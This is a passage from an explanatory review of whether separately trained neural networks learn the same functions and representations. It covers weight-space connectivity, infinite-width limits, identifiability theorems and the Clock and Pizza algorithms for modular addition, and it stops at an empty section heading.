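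Suppose two classifiers each have 200 ReLU units and no bias terms. A uses only the first hundred units, B uses only the last hundred, and all their other weights are zero. Averaging the two networks' weights halves each unit's input and output weights, so each unit contributes a quarter of what it did before. The merged network's output is half the average of A's and B's outputs, so it picks the same class as an ensemble of the two. It may be very accurate even if A and B rely on unrelated features.

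Something like this may happen in practice too. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Ainsworth and colleagues found that some networks on the line had a lower test loss than either endpoint. If the endpoints had been identical after reordering, every network on the line would have had the same loss.

### Extending the test to transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have other symmetries besides reordering. In their attention layers, one set of weights produces "queries" and another produces "keys", which affect the result only through their products. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix therefore leaves the output unchanged if the key weights are adjusted to cancel it. The vectors that pass between layers can also be rotated in any way without changing the output, as long as the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match.

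Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that reordering neurons alone often leaves loss barriers between transformers. When they included broader symmetries, such as rotations, the barriers were low or zero between separately trained image transformers and between separately trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model. Their approach can also align transformers of different widths, because a rotation can place a narrow network's vectors inside a wider network's space.

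In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) adjusted both networks instead of holding one fixed. They report barriers near zero for language models with 160 million weights and small barriers for models with billions, so the barrier doesn't simply vanish as models grow. But language models usually gain layers as well as width as they grow, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that in earlier work on image classifiers, connections improved with width and worsened with depth.

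Li and Shen train their transformations to lower the loss along the line between two networks. The transformations can't change what either network computes, so the low-loss line is real. But because the training searches a vast family of equivalent weight settings for the one that gives the best result, the line is weaker evidence that the networks are similar than an alignment found without using the loss would be.

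### Infinitely wide networks

Wide networks can also become independent of the seed through averaging. A hidden layer contributes to the output through a sum over its units, each of which starts with its own random weights. If every unit contributes a small enough share of the sum, the random differences average out, just as the mean of ten thousand dice rolls barely varies. The result depends on the network's *parameterisation*, the rules for how the starting weights and the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) change with the width N.

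In the neural tangent kernel limit, the output is the sum over units divided by √N. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, explain that the features in the hidden layers then change by only about 1/√N during training. In the limit they don't change at all, and the network behaves like a regression on fixed features. A function K(x, x′), the kernel, describes how strongly a training step on input x′ affects the output at x, and it is the same for every seed. If the loss is the squared error and there is one training example, with input x₁ and answer y₁, training ends at

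f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)] · (y₁ − f₀(x₁)),

where f₀ is the network's function before training.

The regression with two weights follows this formula exactly. Its kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, so K is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 2 between (1, 1) and itself. A run with starting weights (1, −1) initially outputs 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1), so it ends with 1 + ½·(2 − 0) = 2 at (1, 0), as in the table. In the wide-network limit, the kernel doesn't depend on the seed, but f₀ does, and dividing by √N doesn't make f₀ shrink as the network widens. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore still disagree on new inputs unless their outputs start at zero or are averaged over many seeds.

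The mean-field limit divides the sum by N instead. The initial output then shrinks towards zero as the network widens, but raising the learning rate with N lets the features keep changing. In the limit, the hidden units of a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution, which changes during training in the same way for every seed. Two networks trained from different seeds compute the same function, although their individual units differ. In each hidden layer, the dot products between the representations of different inputs also agree, so the networks' representations match by CKA.

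The maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, is equivalent to mean-field scaling and extends it to other architectures, including transformers. Compared with the usual settings, it starts the output weights much smaller in wide networks and adjusts the learning rate for each type of layer. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) state in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that networks under μP approach their limit with an error of order 1/√N, where N is the width, so a network 100 times wider should be about ten times closer.

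Ma and colleagues also point out that each rule contains a constant that engineers are free to choose, so the standard settings and μP can agree exactly at any one width. The parameterisation matters only when comparing networks of different widths. Vyas and colleagues set up image classifiers under neural tangent kernel scaling and under μP so that they behaved identically at a width of 128. As the networks got wider, those under neural tangent kernel scaling trained more slowly and performed worse, while those under μP trained slightly faster. The solution that wide networks approach therefore depends on how they are scaled up.

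### Seeds and widths in practice

Vyas and colleagues tested how closely real networks follow the infinite-width limit under μP, mostly in experiments where the networks saw little or no repeated data. They compared losses and individual predictions, and found that the width required to follow the limit closely depends on the task.

| Task | Training | Width at which networks closely match wider ones |
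|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | one pass through 5 million images | about 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | four passes with heavily altered copies | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text | one pass | about 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range engineers use. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind. Wider networks stayed close to the limit for longer.

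A narrow network's shortfall relative to an infinitely wide one has two parts, variance and bias. The variance is between networks trained from different random seeds. It falls in inverse proportion to width, so a network four times as wide has about a quarter of the variance, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. The bias is the gap that remains between the averaged narrow networks and the infinitely wide one.

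Suppose a very wide network outputs 1.0 for some input, and three narrow ones output 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The narrow networks' outputs average 0.7, with a variance of about 0.007, but the squared gap between that average and the wide network's output is 0.09. Averaging more narrow networks wouldn't close that gap.

In the experiments, too, the bias of narrow networks was much larger than their variance. Most of the difference between these narrow networks and wide ones was the same from seed to seed, so the narrow networks resembled each other more than they resembled a wide network, contrary to the common picture that each small network finds its own solution. A single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones, and harder tasks produced larger biases.

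The bias may partly reflect slower learning. Vyas and colleagues study a simplified case with fixed features, in which the error splits into independent components that shrink at different speeds. Narrow and wide networks have nearly the same set of speeds, but narrow networks start with more of their error in the slow components. Suppose a fast component shrinks as e^(−2t) and a slow one as e^(−0.2t). If a wide network starts with 10% of its error in the slow component and a narrow one with 20%, then at t = 2 the wide network has about 8% of its original error left and the narrow one about 15%. In this simplified case, the narrow network would eventually catch up, but a real one might not, because it may be unable to express the function the wide one learns.

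How closely networks of different widths agree depends on the parameterisation. With the usual settings and a fixed learning rate, the widest text models in the experiments failed to learn properly, and the others' predictions didn't approach a common value in any regular way.

Whether wide networks agree also depends on the amount of data. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 images, performance on those images continued to differ between widths and seeds, even for the widest networks, but the differences on test images approached zero. They then trained networks on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, which the networks could memorise. This time wide networks differed considerably on test images as well, the variance between seeds was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

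Vyas and colleagues hold training time fixed as width grows. They make no claim about increasing both together, which developers usually do when they build larger models. A network trained for longer must be wider to stay close to the infinite-width solution, so a new model can be wider than its predecessor and still finish training no closer to that solution.

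## When equal performance forces equal representations

Two networks with identical outputs can still have different representations, because later layers can undo a change to an earlier one. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if equal output probabilities force equal weights. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense because they have symmetries. For example, reordering a layer's units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. A weaker form of identifiability requires only that equal outputs force equal representations, up to a stated class of transformations.

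### Models that score answers with a dot product

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this weaker property for a large family of models. Each model turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers and gives every possible answer y a vector g(y) of the same length. The probability of an answer depends on the dot product of the two vectors:

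p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. In GPT-2, f(x) is the last hidden layer's vector for the text so far, and g(y) is an entry in a table with one vector for each of about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words).

Now multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The new score is

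(A f(x))·((A⁻¹)ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y),

so no output changes. Equal outputs therefore can't determine f more precisely than up to an invertible matrix.

Roeder and colleagues' proof that f has no other freedom is short. For two answers a and b, the ratio of their probabilities removes the sum in the denominator:

log( p(a|x) / p(b|x) ) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If a second model, with f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, its right-hand side must have the same value. Taking M pairs of answers gives M such equations, which combine into L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x), where the columns of L are the differences g(a) − g(b) and the columns of L′ are the differences g′(a) − g′(b). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x). The matrix (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input, so it is the A from before.

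The *diversity condition* requires L and L′ to be invertible. The differences between answer vectors must therefore point in M independent directions, which takes at least M + 1 answers. The condition fails if, for example, M = 2 and the only answers are "cat", with vector (1, 0), and "dog", with vector (−1, 0). The second coordinate of f(x) then never affects a score, so one network could store the brightness of the image there and another could store noise. The smallest GPT-2 has enough answers, since its M is 768 and it has far more tokens than that.

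The theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and both models must have the same M.

### Identical outputs, different neighbours

The matrix A can change an input's nearest neighbour. Suppose a network represents three inputs as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first input's nearest neighbour is the second, at a distance of 1. If A stretches the first axis threefold, the second input moves to (3, 0), and the first input's nearest neighbour is now the third, at a distance of 2. Dividing the first coordinate of every g(y) by three cancels the stretch, so all the outputs stay the same.

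For these three inputs, CKA between the two representations is only about 0.75, and mKNN with k = 1 is 2/3, so networks with identical outputs can score low on either measure. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is better suited to testing the theorem. It finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate as strongly as possible, and the average correlation here is 1.

Roeder and colleagues used CCA to test whether networks with limited training come close to the theorem's ideal. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to match the top part of an image with its bottom part. With the amount of data fixed, they varied the width of the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units while keeping the representation at 64 numbers. Wider networks had more linearly similar representations, as did networks trained on more data. Since they varied width and data separately, either seems able to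 raise the similarity on its own. In four released GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last layers were more linearly related across models than three earlier layers were. The theorem would suggest this result, although it doesn't strictly apply to these models because they have different values of M.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equal representations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from linearly related.

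A small version of their construction has four classes and M = 2. Network 1 spaces the answer vectors for cat, dog, car and lorry 90 degrees apart, in that order, around a circle of radius ρ. Network 2 does the same in the order cat, car, dog, lorry. In both networks, f(x) has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct answer's vector. No linear map turns one set of representations into the other, because cats and cars have opposite representations in network 1, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in network 2 they are 90 degrees apart.

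For a picture of a cat, both networks give "cat" the score ρ. Only their scores for the wrong answers differ: "dog" scores 0 in network 1 and −ρ in network 2, while "car" scores −ρ in network 1 and 0 in network 2. The divergence is about 0.13 when ρ = 3 and about 0.0005 when ρ = 10. It shrinks because both networks give almost all the probability to the right answer as ρ grows, and the divergence gives very little weight to answers with tiny probabilities. But the representations depend on those tiny probabilities just as much as on the large one.

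In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the answer vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001. They also prove that two classifiers can both have training loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations with no linear match. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't guarantee that two models' representations match.

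They found a milder case in practice when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier twice with a two-dimensional representation. In one run, the truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, 1.19 and 1.18, but the CCA correlation between the representations was only 0.55. The divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal, and the pair shows only that networks can perform equally well with different representations. Each cluster also has few neighbours when ten classes share a plane, which may make such rearrangements more likely than in a normal network.

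Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between outputs, which compares rescaled log-probabilities, so disagreements about unlikely answers count fully. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation and a dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match. The bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for a representation as large as the smallest GPT-2's. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, that threshold was 0.25, but their distance was about 1.55.

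Finally, Nielsen and colleagues tested whether wider networks are more alike. They sorted random points in a plane into classes by angle and trained networks from 20 seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks had closer outputs by the stricter distance, less variation between pairs, and more similar representations. The task and data were the same at every width, so this is a fair test of size, though on a very simple problem. They kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy, which with six classes left 16 of the 20 networks at width 16 and all 20 at width 256. Removing the failures probably made the narrow networks look more alike than they were, so the filter is unlikely to explain the trend. They compared only networks of the same width, so the results don't show whether wide networks match narrow ones.

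### Why contrastive learners might agree on distances

Under linear identifiability, one model's representation can still be a stretched version of another's. Huh and colleagues derive a stronger result for idealized contrastive learners, in which the distances between represented inputs must also agree. Such a learner has to distinguish positive pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, whose two observations were drawn independently. It scores each pair by the dot product f(a)·f(b), where f(a) and f(b) are its representations of the two observations.

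If positive and negative pairs are equally common, the odds that a pair is positive are P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)). The numerator is the probability that a and b occur close together, and the denominator is the probability of drawing both by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). It is positive for observations that occur together more often than chance would predict. The learner's loss is lowest when its scores match these log-odds, up to an offset that could at first depend on a. But swapping a and b changes neither the dot product nor the PMI, so the offset must be one constant c:

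f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ) + c.

Suppose a world has two events, sun and rain, that each occur half the time, and two nearby moments have the same weather 80% of the time. The PMI of sun with sun, and of rain with rain, is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. The PMI of sun with rain is log(0.1/0.25), or about −0.92. The constant c cancels in the squared distance between sun and rain, which is 0.47 + 0.47 + 2 × 0.92, or about 2.8.

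A network trained on photographs and one trained on weather reports would both arrive at this distance if the observations are *bijective*, meaning that every event produces exactly one photograph and one report, and each photograph or report comes from only one event. The probabilities are then the same for photographs, reports and events. If the reports described both sun and rain as "mild", the text network would have only one point where the image network has two.

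The result is stronger than linear identifiability because the same f appears on both sides of the dot product. There is no separate g to offset a stretch in f, so only rotations and reflections leave the scores unchanged. Ideal learners of this kind would therefore match perfectly on both CKA and mKNN.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for bijective observations, and that real observations lose information and contain randomness. The argument also requires the world's probabilities to vary smoothly enough that some f can reproduce the PMI exactly. The target depends on what counts as "close together". If a longer time window lowered the share of matching weather from 80% to 60%, the squared distance between sun and rain would fall to about 0.8.

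### How training chooses among equivalent representations

When many representations give the same outputs, the training procedure may still favour one of them, as the gradient penalty does in the deep linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang study. In their proof, they multiply one layer's weights by an invertible matrix and the next layer's by its inverse, which changes the gradients but not the output. As the matrix varies, one layer's contribution to the penalty falls while the other's rises, so the total is lowest where the two balance. Applying this condition to every pair of neighbouring layers fixes the representations up to rotation and scaling.

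Networks with one hidden layer show why this balance can make networks agree even when their inputs differ. Suppose the correct output consists of two independent features, each with variance 1, plus noise. Network A receives the features unchanged, and network B receives the second one multiplied by four. Minimizing the gradient penalty gives the two features equal variance in both networks' hidden layers, so CKA is 1. Very weak weight decay instead balances the sizes of the weights before and after the hidden layer. The features still have equal variance in network A, but in network B the second has four times the variance of the first, and CKA falls to about 0.86.

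Ziyin and Chuang note that the two kinds of balance often conflict, so weight decay can break the perfect match. Errors that depend on the input, as when a linear network has to fit a curve, also break it. They also cite evidence that networks trained on unrelated data don't align at all.

If training has no such penalty, the starting weights can determine which solution it reaches. Shi and colleagues prove this for linear autoencoders, which encode an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. If the input has one feature, the encoder multiplies it by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so reconstruction is perfect when ew = 1. Gradient descent with extremely small steps changes e in proportion to w, and w in equal proportion to e, so e² − w² stays constant. A run that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends with e² = w² = 1, while one that starts with e² − w² = 1.5 ends with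 e² = 2 and w² = ½.

With two independent features of variance 1, one run might start with e² − w² equal to 1.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and another run with the reverse. The first run ends with hidden variances of 2 and 1, the second with 1 and 2. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, but the CKA between them is 0.8. Shi and colleagues prove that two such runs from independent random starts almost surely have a CKA below 1, and that more data doesn't close the gap. Weight decay closes it by selecting solutions where e² = w². Making the decoder the transpose of the encoder also closes it, and small starting weights nearly do.

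An input keeps its k nearest neighbours under stretching if the gap between its distances to the kth and (k+1)th neighbours is large enough compared with the stretch. For k = 10, the squared distances to the 10th and 11th neighbours typically differ by only a few percent, so the guarantee holds only for mild stretching.

Shi and colleagues recorded their main predictions before testing them. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of autoencoders met the study's thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement on all three was reliable from about 4,000 samples.

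The same predictions were less accurate for image networks trained on CIFAR-5m. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on both distances and neighbours, as expected. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, where Shi and colleagues had predicted unreliable agreement. Small starting weights also helped less than predicted. The theorem's mechanism therefore seems real, but it is a poor predictor of how much networks differ in practice.

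### How different objectives bend distances

Shi and colleagues' other theorem on separately trained models concerns two contrastive learners with different objectives. One minimizes InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, and the other minimizes the spectral contrastive loss. In a simplified world with a finite number of inputs, and with enough data, the first learner's dot products follow the PMI, up to scale and a constant, while the second's follow its exponential. If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's is

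2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))),

where t is a positive constant called the temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 become about 1.26, 1.73 and 1.90. The order stays the same, so both learners have the same nearest neighbours and mKNN is 1. But the long distances shrink relative to the short ones, and CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners receive.

Simulations of this simplified world confirmed the main predictions, though exact agreement on the order took a great deal of data. When all distances among eight inputs were compared, none of 96 pairs agreed completely at up to 270 million examples, but 94 did at 17 billion.

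The theorem's prediction did not hold for networks trained on 500,000 CIFAR-5m images. In all 64 pairs, the two networks differed even in which images were neighbours. Allowing any order-preserving transformation of the distances removed only about 15% of the mismatch left after a linear adjustment, compared with 100% for the transformation in the theorem. More data might have made the neighbours more similar, but the small effect of the transformation suggests that the two objectives also led the networks to learn different relations among the images.

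### Which conditions depend on size

In Huh and colleagues' derivation, f needs enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI, but widening it further does not increase agreement. Size also matters only up to a threshold in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem.

Widening the last hidden layer can remove the guarantee that equal outputs force equivalent representations. With ten classes, the answer vectors have at most nine independent differences. A classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer therefore fails the diversity condition, and equal outputs leave at least 503 directions of its representation undetermined. Widening earlier layers does not have this effect, and adding answers to the task can restore the condition.

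The other conditions concern the data, the objective or the training procedure. The choice of contrastive loss determines whether distances can agree, and weight decay, gradient noise and starting weights determine which of many equivalent representations a run reaches. Training on more tasks can also determine the representation, without any change in network size. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study yes-or-no tasks whose answers all depend on the same few hidden features of the input. A network can solve a task that uses only one of three features without learning the other two. They prove that training on many varied tasks recovers the space of all the shared features, with an error that shrinks as tasks are added, while training on one randomly chosen task can't guarantee this. In their simulation,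 the error fell as the number of tasks rose, even with the total number of training examples fixed.

None of these theorems explains why similarity kept rising with width in the experiments of Roeder and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues. One possible reason is that narrow networks more often fail to train well, as some of Nielsen and colleagues' did. Another comes from the infinite-width limits. Under scalings such as μP, networks from different seeds approach the same function as they get wider, and if the set of answers is diverse enough, networks that compute the same function must have last layers that match up to a linear map.

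## Small networks trained on one arithmetic task

Addition modulo a fixed number is a standard test case for working out what a network's units compute. The task is narrow, every question has a known right answer, and a network with one hidden layer can learn it perfectly. If small networks trained on a narrow task tend to learn different solutions, the differences should show up here.

By contrast, the *universality hypothesis* predicts that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected units that carries out part of the computation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) credits the hypothesis to Yixuan Li and colleagues and to Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's group reported in 2020 that many image classifiers have similar curve detectors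 in their early layers. If the hypothesis is true, what researchers learn from the internals of small networks should also apply to large ones. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if it's false, the field should shift towards automated methods that work directly on large models.

### The Clock algorithm

On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 wraps around to 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do the same kind of addition with 113 numbers instead of 12, and worked out how it found the answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this three-step method the *Clock* algorithm.

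- **Place the numbers on a circle.** Each number t gets the angle 30t degrees, measured anticlockwise from the right. So 9 sits at 270°, which is the point (0, −1), and 5 sits at 150°, which is about (−0.87, 0.5).
- **Add the angles.** The network does this by multiplying coordinates. The new horizontal coordinate is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new vertical one is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, the position of 2.
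- **Score every possible answer.** The score of a candidate c is the dot product of this point with c's own point, which equals cos(30°·(a + b − c)). The right answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.

The right answer's lead is only 0.13, so a little noise could produce a mistake. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network reduces this risk by running the same procedure on several circles with different *frequencies*. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the usual angle. At frequency 5 a step is 150°, so 1 and 3 are almost opposite 2 and score −0.87. Adding the scores from frequencies 1 and 5 gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1.

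### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's. Attention layers can do this because they multiply one set of numbers by weights that depend on another. Zhong and colleagues removed this ability by fixing the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could only add the two inputs' vectors. The networks still learned the task, but using a different method, the *Pizza* algorithm.

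It starts with the same circle and takes the midpoint of the two vectors. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is about (−0.43, −0.25), which is 0.5 from the centre at an angle of 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre. Those of 7 + 7 and 8 + 6 are also at 210°, while those of 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 are at 30°, on the opposite side. Each of the 12 answers has its own line, and the lines cut the disc into slices.

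To get the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. The network can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value: |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). A simple version of the procedure that Zhong and colleagues describe maps 9 and 5 to the point (0.18, 0.35), at about 63°. The nearest number is 2, at 60°.

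In the idealized version, the score of a candidate c is

|cos(15°·(a − b))| · cos(30°·(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the length of the midpoint vector, and the second is the Clock's score. The algorithm's weakness is the first factor, which equals 1 for 7 + 7 and 0.5 for 9 + 5, but zero for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the network can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3, even though the answers should be 2 and 0.

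Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have very short midpoint vectors. Several circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. A trained Pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly when the researchers kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles answered every question correctly.

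### What decides between Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures for sorting networks automatically. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the score responds to a small change in each of the two input vectors. In a Pizza network, the score depends only on the sum of the vectors, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In an ideal one-circle Clock, the response to one input depends on the other, and for inputs 9 and 5 the measure is cos(120°) = −0.5.

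*Distance irrelevance* is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mostly on the difference a − b, as in the Pizza, and closer to 1 if the difference hardly matters. The network with constant attention had a symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, compared with 0.33 and 0.85 for a standard transformer. The Pizza formula also fit the constant-attention network's scores better, explaining 99% of their variation on each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

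Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers, varying their attention from constant to normal and their width from 32 to 512. The solution changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention moved toward normal. Wider networks needed attention closer to normal to learn a Clock. The researchers suggest this is because widening a network makes its linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight remains a single number. At a width of 1,024, they found a Pizza even with normal attention, although it took several tries.

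At some attention settings, narrow networks tend to learn the Clock and wide ones tend to learn the Pizza, so increasing the width can change the solution even when the task stays the same. The larger network's method isn't more reliable, because the Pizza does worse on opposite inputs.

The evidence on initial weights is weaker. Zhong and colleagues state that small changes in initialisation can also lead to a different algorithm, but they did not vary only the starting weights across a range of settings. The several runs at width 1,024 suggest that the seed matters, at least near the boundary. Some networks may also use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

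The comparison also leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed the test for circles. In the rest, the numbers formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The test was strict, and sine waves of different frequencies can produce such looping curves, so some of these networks may be less unusual than they look. Still, the networks may have learned more than two algorithms.

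### Combining reorderings

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks that involve combining elements of a group. A group is a set of moves in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single move in the set, and every move can be undone by a move in the set. The rotations of a dial form a group, and so do the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to take two moves and predict the single move that has the same effect.

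They proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations in the mathematical sense, which differs from the sense used so far. A representation here assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two moves' matrices gives the matrix of the combined move. The network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal and is highest when that matrix is the identity. For the dial, the matrices are rotations. Rotating by 270° and then by 150° is the same as rotating by 60°, and the trace for candidate c is 2·cos(30°·(a + b − c)). This is twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case of the algorithm.

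A group can have several basic representations, and a network can use any combination that is enough for the task. For reorderings of five objects, the simplest assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Another, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two explained 85% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Removing the standard representation's matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

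Chughtai and colleagues then tested seven groups on two architectures, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used some version of the algorithm. But across 50 seeds on the reordering task, with the same architecture and data, networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. The researchers call this evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks learn circuits from the same family, and against *strong universality*, in which they learn the same circuits.

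Dashiell Stander and colleagues also challenged the weak version in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They reverse-engineered networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on *cosets* instead of matrix products, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025).

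A subgroup divides a larger group into equal-sized classes called cosets. For example, the 24 reorderings of five objects that move the first object to place 3 form a coset. A network can combine two reorderings using only their cosets. If b moves an object to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, then doing b and then a moves that object to place 5.

The two accounts differ on how the units compute the network's scores, and they are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. Suppose a coset-based network gives each candidate reordering one point for every object it sends to the right place. The correct reordering gets 5 points and any other gets at most 3. This score is always one more than the trace in the standard representation, so a matrix-based network could rank every candidate identically and with the same margins.

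### A proposed common algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the solutions to modular addition, including the Clock and the Pizza, are versions of one algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, if no two factors of a product share a divisor other than 1, the remainders from dividing a number by each factor determine the remainder from dividing it by the product.

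Since 12 = 3 × 4, the Chinese remainder theorem applies to addition on the 12-hour dial, such as 9 + 5. When divided by 3, the numbers 9 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the answer leaves a remainder of 2 and must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. When divided by 4, both leave 1, so the answer leaves 2 and must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, and a circle of the right frequency puts all its members at the same point. At frequency 4, for example, each step is 120°, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 coincide.

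A prime such as 59 has no such factors, so no two numbers land on the same point. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that land close together. On the dial's frequency-5 circle, the closest numbers to 2 are 7 and 9, so {9, 2, 7} is an approximate coset. On the frequency-1 circle, {1, 2, 3} is one, and again only 2 is in both. In the proposed algorithm, a network has a few frequencies, its units respond to different approximate cosets on each circle, and the output layer adds up their contributions.

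McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus is 59 and each circle contributes a score between −1 and 1, four random frequencies give at least even odds that the right answer outscores every other by more than 0.4. When the modulus is squared, to 3,481, seven frequencies are enough for at least the same lead.

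They tested the account on transformers with either constant or normal attention and on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention layers. The networks had one to four layers and were trained under many settings, with both prime and composite moduli.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit sine waves to first-layer units | Close fit in all the architectures |
| Replace units with the fitted waves | Accuracy stayed at 100% over a large range of settings |
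| Fit the same simple waves to deeper layers | Worked in MLPs, but transformers also needed waves in a + b |
| Vary the modulus | The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically |
| Use 66, which has factors | Networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets |
| Widen the network | Single sine waves fitted the units better |

The one large exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every available frequency (all 29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cut the number to a handful, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

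The proposal's main weakness is that approximate cosets are a very broad category. Any sine wave is high for numbers that land near its peak and low for the others, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that all sinusoidal units satisfy their theorem. A network whose units are sine waves therefore counts as an example of the algorithm almost by definition. The substantive findings are that the units are sine waves in so many architectures and that a few frequencies are usually enough. McCracken and colleagues also accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute their features in very different ways. They tested only modular addition, so extending the idea to reorderings depends on the work of Stander's team, and they only conjecture that it applies to other groups.

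### Whether the Clock exists in trained networks

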